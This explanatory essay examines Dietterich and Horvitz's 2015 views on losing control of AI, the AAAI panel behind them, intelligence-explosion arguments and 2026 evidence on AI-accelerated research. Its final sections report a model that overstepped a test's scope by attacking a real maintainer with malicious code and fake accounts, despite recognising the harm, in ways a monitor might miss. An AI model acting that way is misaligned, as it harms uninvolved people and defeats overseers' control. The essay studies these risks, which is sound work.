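# Loss of control of AI in Dietterich and Horvitz's "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015)

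## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–09 conclude about losing control of AI?

*Rise of Concerns About AI* is a three-page opinion article that Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published in October 2015 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, was a former president. They judged the risk of people losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future" but asked computer scientists to study it. They had put an earlier version online in January 2015 as *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of their position goes back to a panel that Horvitz convened in 2008 and on which Dietterich sat.

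Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. The most serious version involves superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) described the fear as one of superintelligences "that do not act in accordance with human wishes". He noted that some writers expect them to emerge through slow refinement and others through rapid gains in capability.

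The British statistician I. J. Good called this rapid climb an intelligence explosion. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) reproduces a 1965 passage in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that later writers often omit this condition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized a similar idea as the "singularity", and the technologist Ray Kurzweil turned it into a hopeful forecast.

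### The panel and its model

Horvitz told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", given how many people had begun to voice concern about intelligent machines. He was not persuaded himself, and said in the same interview that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture.

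Grosz and Stone, who were both members of the panel, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a largely internal reflection on the state of the field. But the panel's task included control from the start. The terms of reference on AAAI's page for the panel cite Good and Vinge and call for a response to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". They also commit the members to addressing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" in their report, and to considering whether researchers needed guidelines or autonomous systems needed built-in constraints.

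AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Dietterich, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden were also members. The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress, popular concerns and control; Milind Tambe led the one on nearer-term disruptive advances; and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. The members were leading AI researchers, but Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from machine ethics, the small field concerned with building moral constraints into machines, had attended the panel's meeting.

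The panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, after several months of discussion by email and telephone. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. They had already halted some experiments because they were worried about biohazards, and their conference led to guidelines under which research could continue.

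Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report they issued that August, said they shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility among scientists and hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the 1975 report, for scientists and the public alike. They chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They thought the two cases were otherwise different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability to modify genes, and had met during a moratorium on the work. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, whose interest had grown because of a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

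Selman later described another difference between AI and the DNA experiments in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. The DNA experiments carried immediate risks for researchers and the population, and physical containment was a significant step towards dealing with them. AI researchers might agree to ban a particular product, such as autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because driving and trading systems use them too. Unlike the differences in the interim report, this one makes AI harder to control than the DNA experiments were.

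### What the interim report contains

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, reported the findings on control under the heading of McAllester's subgroup. They began with the subgroup's view that laypeople, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the wide range of ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Some expected utopia and others catastrophe. The chairs wrote that both visions frighten people because both promise radical change, often based on the idea that people will lose control of the machines they create.

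The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". "Overall" describes the balance of opinion in the group, but the chairs did not give the number of dissenters, a probability or a time frame. The skepticism about loss of control covered only the "large-scale" kind, and the panel took smaller failures seriously. Tambe's subgroup wanted "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control" and machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Waltz's subgroup discussed who should be liable for the "costly, unforeseen behaviors" of autonomous systems.

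Despite their scepticism, the members broadly agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so as to minimize unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that what it does will stay within stated limits. The members had reviewed existing work of this kind, and the chairs compared some of it to the Laws of Robotics that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Horvitz wrote in 2014 that much remained to be done with theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, and that advances there would be relevant to worries about loss of control.

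Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs thought this technical work would help people understand how likely such processes are and what risks each kind carries. The request is a little at odds with the panel's scepticism, because people who still lack a good definition of an event have probably not worked out how likely it is. The scepticism seems to reflect experienced researchers' sense of where their field stood more than the result of an analysis.

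The advice on communication was firmer. The group suggested telling people and organizations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", while turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Within a page, the account moved from scepticism to low likelihood and comfort without a new argument. The panel favoured precaution on one shorter-term challenge, malicious software built with AI that learns about its victims and acts on what it learns. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which anyone had built such software, but they reported a shared view that research on defences should start before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

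### Comfort without the rationale

The New York Times had already described the panel rather differently in July, reporting that scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. According to a later passage in the article, which was closer to what the chairs would write, participants "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Neither idea quite matches Good's scenario, which starts with a machine that people build on purpose and requires no central superintelligence. Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had changed his thinking, but he singled out the mass of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

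Members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk was a regular subject, complained that the panel had expressed comfort about the risk but published nothing to justify it. In January 2011 one of them emailed McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, to ask whether there had been any progress in "sharing the rationale". His reply, which Crowley (2011) posted with permission in *Open Thread, January 2011*, showed that he did not share the comfort the group had proposed to spread. He wrote that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades" and was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

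Horvitz, too, was less settled than the interim report suggests. Another participant in Crowley's thread quoted an interview in which Horvitz said the idea that a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. When asked whether the singularity was therefore ridiculous, he answered "Well, no", and spoke of "mixed feelings". In a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control as one of the panel's findings. Six years had passed by then, and her example of a technical surprise, deep learning, may reflect hindsight, but her account of the disagreement fits McAllester's email.

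The chairs gave very few reasons for their verdict. The best one appears well away from it, in their comparison with 1975, where they say that progress in AI had been gradual and that researchers found it slow. This supports the view that loss of control was a distant prospect in 2009, but it has little bearing on what would happen once machines became much more capable. The remarks about novelists, films and futurists explain where popular fears came from, but they don't settle whether those fears are sound.

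Selman also wrote that the panel's general sentiment was that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Its members, he recalled, felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of mind among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machine perception finally starting to work, which let planning and reasoning methods developed over decades use visual and auditory data. The panel's lack of urgency had probably owed much to slow progress, since one run of technical success changed so many researchers' minds.

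Itamar Arel criticized the panel's interim report in a commentary that accompanied the 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment that a breakthrough had not come, and argued that one might still come in the "not so distant future", with deep learning as one promising line of work. He wrote that researchers should assume human-level machines are plausible and ask how much time people would have before they could no longer control where such machines were heading. Dismissing these scenarios, he warned, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". This is a little hard on the panel, which had asked for research on intelligence explosions and had not ruled them out, but it is a fair answer to the panel's advice about reassuring the public. Vinge's reply in the same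 book was much friendlier. He agreed with the panel that better software and hardware for collaboration mattered, and considered them the most important means of securing a good outcome.

The panel's final report could have given a fuller rationale, but it almost certainly never appeared. The New York Times expected it before the end of 2009. In August of that year the chairs wrote that it "has not yet been issued", and the 2012 reprint carries the same words. In 2026, AAAI's page offers only the interim report, a link to the newspaper's coverage and the slides from a public briefing in July 2009. IJCAI's notice of the briefing, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Dietterich among the speakers. Grosz and Stone refer readers to AAAI's page for the panel's findings. Horvitz's *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) also cites the page but doesn't cite a final report.

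Horvitz put his effort into a successor to the panel, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford. In the 2014 essay that set out its agenda, he listed loss of control among the topics and left open whether the feared outcomes were possible. He wrote that researchers should address the anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", either by showing that such outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

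## What did Dietterich and Horvitz say about losing control in 2015?

While Horvitz was setting up AI100, the fear of losing control of AI reached a much wider public. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015) described in *Taking superintelligence seriously* as exploring the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilization. Famous people from outside computer science gave blunter warnings, some of which the BBC collected in January 2015 in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought advanced AI could "spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, compared work on AI to "summoning the demon".

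Horvitz, the Microsoft Research chief in the headline, disagreed. He said of the worry that people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He reasoned that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems.

Horvitz, Hawking and Musk nevertheless all signed the same open letter that month. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI more useful to society as well as more capable, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Dietterich is second on the list of signatories and Horvitz is third. The letter mentions neither superintelligence nor loss of control, which helps to explain how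 people who disagreed about both could sign it.

A research agenda with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, accompanied the letter and went further. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) thanked both Dietterich and Horvitz for their feedback on it. They considered the chance that researchers would build AI able to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that this chance need only be "nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment in long-term safety, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also proposed specific work on control, such as designing systems that would not try to avoid being shut down or given a new purpose.

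Dietterich and Horvitz published the January essay about two weeks after the letter, and the viewpoint, their revised version, in October.

### Two ways of losing control

*Rise of Concerns About AI* first describes at length what AI was already doing for people and admits that researchers had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz then turn to warnings about losing control, which they attribute to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science". Several of these speculations involved an "intelligence chain reaction", in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself, leading to Good's intelligence explosion.

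They gave one reason to doubt this possibility, which was that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They added that nobody had yet done formal work to explore the possibility deeply. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem.

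Dietterich (2015) explained why in his own essay, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that nearly all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, which means that, as far as anyone knows, the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. Examples include finding the best strategy in a game and working out the structure of a molecule. If each added element doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. More computing power alone therefore helps little, and progress usually depends on finding structure in the problem that allows a shortcut.

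An intelligence explosion, on this account, needs a system that can repeatedly run experiments on the world, discover new shortcuts, use them to design new hardware and algorithms, and give its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. Dietterich thought that experiments and automated design were already feasible. He knew of no system that had taken the last of these steps, which he considered the dangerous one. But he did not expect the supply of shortcuts to run out, and he concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

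Dietterich had held much the same view the year before, partly for a more practical reason. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he saw no evidence that a chain reaction was likely, though he did not rule it out. He also pointed out that most intelligent systems could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, a learning assistant he had worked on for the US military's research agency, filled its disks in about a week.

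Dietterich and Horvitz also left some room for doubt, writing directly after the sentence on complexity that self-design and optimization "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". The narrator of the video that Communications of the ACM released with the article was less careful, and told viewers that the authors "dismiss" the fear of a sudden explosion. In the same video, Dietterich rejected the nuclear metaphor behind the phrase "chain reaction" and saw no reason to expect a threshold beyond which intelligence would suddenly take off.

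Dietterich and Horvitz then described a danger that does not require superintelligence: someone might give an autonomous system access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons systems, major portions of the world's financial markets or devices that can synthesize billions of biologically active molecules. They also listed "generalized task markets", where people and machines take on pieces of work, presumably because a system could hire others there to do what it could not do itself. They wrote that relying on any computer in these areas is risky, but that an autonomous one without careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms could be especially dangerous, and that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This scenario is the more concrete of their two, and they gave no reason to think it unlikely.

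### "Even if we judge the risks to be very small"

Dietterich and Horvitz concluded from both scenarios that computer scientists must continue to investigate every route to loss of control, "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and distant. This wording does not assert that the risks are very small. "Even if" can mean "even though", but it can also mean that the research is needed whatever one thinks of the odds, and "we" might refer to Dietterich and Horvitz or to computer scientists in general.

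In his 2014 essay, Horvitz clearly meant "even if they are unwarranted" as a hypothetical, because he had just asked whether the feared outcomes were possible. "Rise of Concerns about AI" similarly leaves open whether the risk is significant, with a sentence near the end that begins "If we find there is significant risk".

Most of the evidence still favours reading the phrase as a report of what the two men thought. Horvitz had already said publicly that he did not expect people to lose control. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported that Dietterich told his university's press office in March that machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate humans were more science fiction than scientific fact. That idea is narrower and more lurid than loss of control, but he added that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always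 work". In the viewpoint itself, the next sentence begins "More importantly" and turns to more immediate problems.

So Dietterich and Horvitz probably did think the risk very small, but they worded the sentence so that the case for research would still hold if they were wrong. They never said how small "very small" was, or how many years away "far in the future" might be. They also applied the phrase to every pathway, although their only stated reason for doubt was complexity, which has no bearing on a fairly stupid system in charge of weapons.

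### The nearer risks, and what they asked for

Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to "focus intensively" on five nearer-term risks, which they thought were becoming pressing as society came to rely on AI for high-stakes decisions.

- **Bugs.** Programmers make mistakes in AI software as in any other, and it is hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning will behave properly, above all in situations nobody foresaw. The two suggested a monitoring layer that watches what the system does, checks it against the designer's intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm.
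- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could change how an AI system behaves by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers have encoded.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem.** A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 mph. A system should work out what people intend, they wrote, and know when to stop and "ask for directions".
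- **Shared autonomy.** Control sometimes has to pass quickly between a person and a machine. Pilots who take over from an autopilot may not understand the situation they are in, and the authors cited China Airlines Flight 006 as an example.
- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may already be partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages. The authors thought this needed economic policy as well as computer science.

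Several of these problems overlap with the remote risk that they ranked lower. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences "are variations on this theme" of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, since in each of them people have failed to tell the system correctly how to behave. Shared autonomy is also about control, though on the smaller scale of a single aircraft, for example. A researcher who followed their advice on nearer problems would therefore be doing some work on loss of control, at least if a superintelligence can fail in the same way as a self-driving car.

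The ranking is clearest in what Dietterich and Horvitz asked for. They urged fellow researchers, industry and government funding agencies to give "even more attention" to software quality, cybersecurity and collaboration between people and computers. For the long-term concerns they asked for "scholarly work", but did not call on funders to pay for it. Dietterich had told GiveWell in 2014 that research grants would probably draw more academics into safety, and that funding agencies tended to be less interested in safety than in making AI more capable.

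Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the scholarly work to include deeper study of whether superintelligence "or other pathways" could lead to "even temporary losses of control". This is a low threshold, because it includes failures that people notice and correct, which are far more likely than a permanent takeover. If the study found a significant risk, computer scientists would have to develop and adopt safety practices to "neutralize or minimize" it. Russell and colleagues thought that research on designing systems that accept being switched off was already tractable and useful, and they did not make it wait for such a finding.

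Dietterich and Horvitz named the AAAI panel and AI100 as models for this study. The panel was not a very promising model, because Dietterich had described its meeting, in the same conversation with GiveWell, as interesting but short on concrete results. He had also told GiveWell that AI researchers might not be particularly well suited to questions of AI safety and would need help from other fields. In the viewpoint, he and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists "must take a leadership role", though they wanted economists and political scientists involved too.

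### From the January essay to the October viewpoint

The January essay was more dismissive. Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that some comments raised the possibility of superintelligent systems that threaten humanity's survival, and that it was natural for new technologies to generate "new anxieties". They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They listed three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. They also discussed the trouble pilots have when they take over from an autopilot, but did not list it as a separate risk.

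By October, Dietterich and Horvitz had cut the sentence about science fiction and added shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects to their list of risks. The closing appeals changed the most. In January they had asked colleagues and funders to study the three risks they had listed. In October they also asked for research on loss of control by any pathway, including temporary losses. They also toned down the example of the self-driving car, which in January had driven at 300 mph "while running over pedestrians".

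One revision, by contrast, removed a broad rule. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz had written that people "must not put AI algorithms in control of potentially-dangerous systems" without a high degree of assurance that they would behave safely. The closest equivalent in the October text is a demand for confidence that systems making high-stakes decisions can survive large-scale cyberattacks, along with a general call to work towards safe behaviour.

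"Rise of Concerns about AI" does not mention its earlier version, so readers can only guess why the text changed. The changes do not show that Dietterich and Horvitz had become more worried. In the October video, Dietterich called the short-term fears "definitely justified" and said that Hollywood's stories of a creation its makers cannot control were far from people's daily experience of AI.

The science-fiction line had meanwhile caused a small dispute on LessWrong. A member posted a long excerpt from the January essay that stopped at that line, under a title that presented Dietterich and Horvitz as playing down the risk. Another member, jsteinhardt, called the excerpt "pretty misleading" because it ended mid-paragraph. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in the essay's next sentence that "we still have a great deal of work to do" on the risks of relying on AI. A third member pointed out that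 both men had signed the open letter.

The original poster replied that quoting Dietterich and Horvitz's own words was hardly inaccurate, but added the missing paragraphs and offered to change the title. The post is now called *(misleading title removed)*. The excerpt did hide their call for more research, but the restored paragraphs concern programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally, and do not soften the remark about doomsday. The poster also complained that the two had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder, and the added paragraphs do not address this.

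## Do their reasons for thinking the risk small hold up?

Dietterich and Horvitz gave one explicit reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which is that computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. Their article also makes loss of control look distant or manageable because they thought researchers had made little progress towards general intelligence and treated stories about runaway superintelligence as cases of bad instructions.

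### Complexity limits

The viewpoint gives the complexity argument one sentence. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had made it more fully for Live Science that January. According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, Littman tested the idea of "runaway intelligence" against Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, and against the NP-completeness of the problems that human intelligence has to solve. The second is much the same obstacle that Dietterich described.

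Together these imply slow progress. If each added element doubles the work, ten years of Moore's law multiply computing power by 32 but let a machine handle only 5 more elements. Exponential growth in hardware then produces only linear growth in the size of the problems a machine can solve, so there is no intelligence explosion.

The technologist Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of AI itself, in posts that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70% of 2. But this overlooks that the team, with an intelligence of 1, has just built a machine with an intelligence of 2. With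 the same time and resources, that machine could build one of 2.8. The next would reach 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. In a follow-up post, Naam starts from this more generous assumption and still finds that almost any nonlinear difficulty prevents a runaway. This argument is better than the first, because Naam allows that machines could improve themselves and denies only that the gains keep growing.

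Branwen replies that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but researchers have solved it for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Theorems about how the work grows with problem size also leave out differences in speed and hardware, which can be enormous between two systems subject to the same limits.

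The limits on computation apply to people too. In a passage that Branwen quotes, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems efficiently, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, and machines already play both better than any person.

Complexity is still relevant. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter granted that there were many exceptions but called complexity "a decent heuristic", especially when it measures the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Complexity is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement, but we can't infer from it how quickly they diminish, and an explosion depends on that. Dietterich partly concedes this in his own essay on the subject, where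 he did not expect the supply of shortcuts to run out.

### A simple growth model

Economists' models of research provide a simple way to begin the formal work that Dietterich and Horvitz found missing. Let A be the level of AI software, roughly how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

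The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress more effort produces, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · R^λ.

As long as people do the research, research effort (R) grows only as fast as laboratories can hire staff and buy computers. If AI does the research, better software (A) also increases R. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

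Small differences between λ and β matter a great deal. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. All the doublings together would then take about eight times as long as the first, after which A would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would slow growth well before then. If λ is 0.2 below β, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

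Researchers also need computers to run experiments, and better software does not automatically supply more of them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI multiplies the labour but computing stays fixed, the growth rate rises only if β is below 0.55. If computing also grows in step with A, β need only be below 1. An explosion is therefore much easier to get when a company can keep buying computers.

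### The acceleration of 2026

Complexity theory does not give values for β and λ, so they have to be estimated from evidence about real research. The best evidence so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

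Both numbers are uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would also buy them more computing power, and that AI's share falls below half once this extra computing power is counted. That argument rests partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, but the two causes are indeed hard to separate.

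Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. This gap is serious because the public cannot see the grounds for METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. In the growth model, that conclusion is a claim that β is low.

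Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that AI must be speeding up researchers' labour by far more than two times, because labour is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra estimated a speedup of four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, since faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace of progress. If the acceleration also compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

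The evidence does not establish that the acceleration compounds. A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion, but it could also come from a single large increase in research effort whose benefits later fade. Progress has sped up this much before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, and links it to the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins at about that time, so the new acceleration seems to come on top of the earlier one.

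METR's other analysis concerns pretraining loss at OpenAI. This measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

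That striking change has a fairly ordinary possible explanation. A pseudonymous LessWrong member, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. Two years of human research and postponed increases in computing would then have arrived together. This catching up would explain the curve even if AI had not sped up its own development.

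Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Two broader capability indexes do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

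Neither analysis shows that λ exceeds β, so neither shows that an intelligence explosion has begun. But the Anthropic findings make the complexity argument look weak. AI already contributes substantially to the research that produces better AI, and the results do not yet show complexity severely limiting this process. Whether that makes AI dangerous today is a separate question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

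### Slow progress

Dietterich and Horvitz's remark in *Rise of Concerns About AI* about the lack of general progress is now badly out of date. It was fair in 2015, when researchers worked mostly on separate abilities such as speech recognition, planning and vision. The same general-purpose models now write software, carry out long tasks on their own and help with scientific research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

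Some of the old caution still applies, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work is harder to establish. But people can no longer cite a lack of general progress as a reason to think loss of control is far away.

### Failed instructions

Dietterich and Horvitz proposed to address the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem with a system that works out what people intend and asks when it is unsure. This approach suits a self-driving car well, because the passenger knows what a reasonable trip looks like and can answer the car's questions.

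The remedy becomes less reliable when a system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Those people may not understand the plans they are asked to approve, and they depend on the system to identify which decisions need approval. A monitoring program is also less reliable if it cannot predict the results of the system's actions.

A system may also understand what people want and do something else. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, which Dietterich and Horvitz cite, that an AI might know its makers did not mean what they wrote into its goals and pursue those goals anyway. Teaching such a system more about human intentions would not fix this. Dietterich and Horvitz did write that AI systems need the "responsibility" as well as the capability to seek feedback, which goes beyond understanding, but they did not explain how engineers could produce that responsibility.

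An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether understanding is enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs.

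Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in all but 3 of 25 cases.

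Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of "motivated reasoning". During the task, Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated, and it often did not consider possible harm. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, though they lacked the training details needed to test this.

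The model may have disregarded what it understood or failed to apply it while working. Either way, it could recognise the harm but did not stop and ask for directions. This behaviour is also a problem for the monitoring layer that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

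This evidence is about cybersecurity exercises, and much of it comes from simulations and from what models wrote about their own reasoning. Later models may be better. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment (whether they reliably act as people intend), so the study can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

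Dietterich and Horvitz's warning that even a fairly unintelligent system could be dangerous if people gave it the wrong resources and too little oversight holds up much better. In the July test, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. These are the kind of ordinary precautions Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind, and people can take them without settling whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

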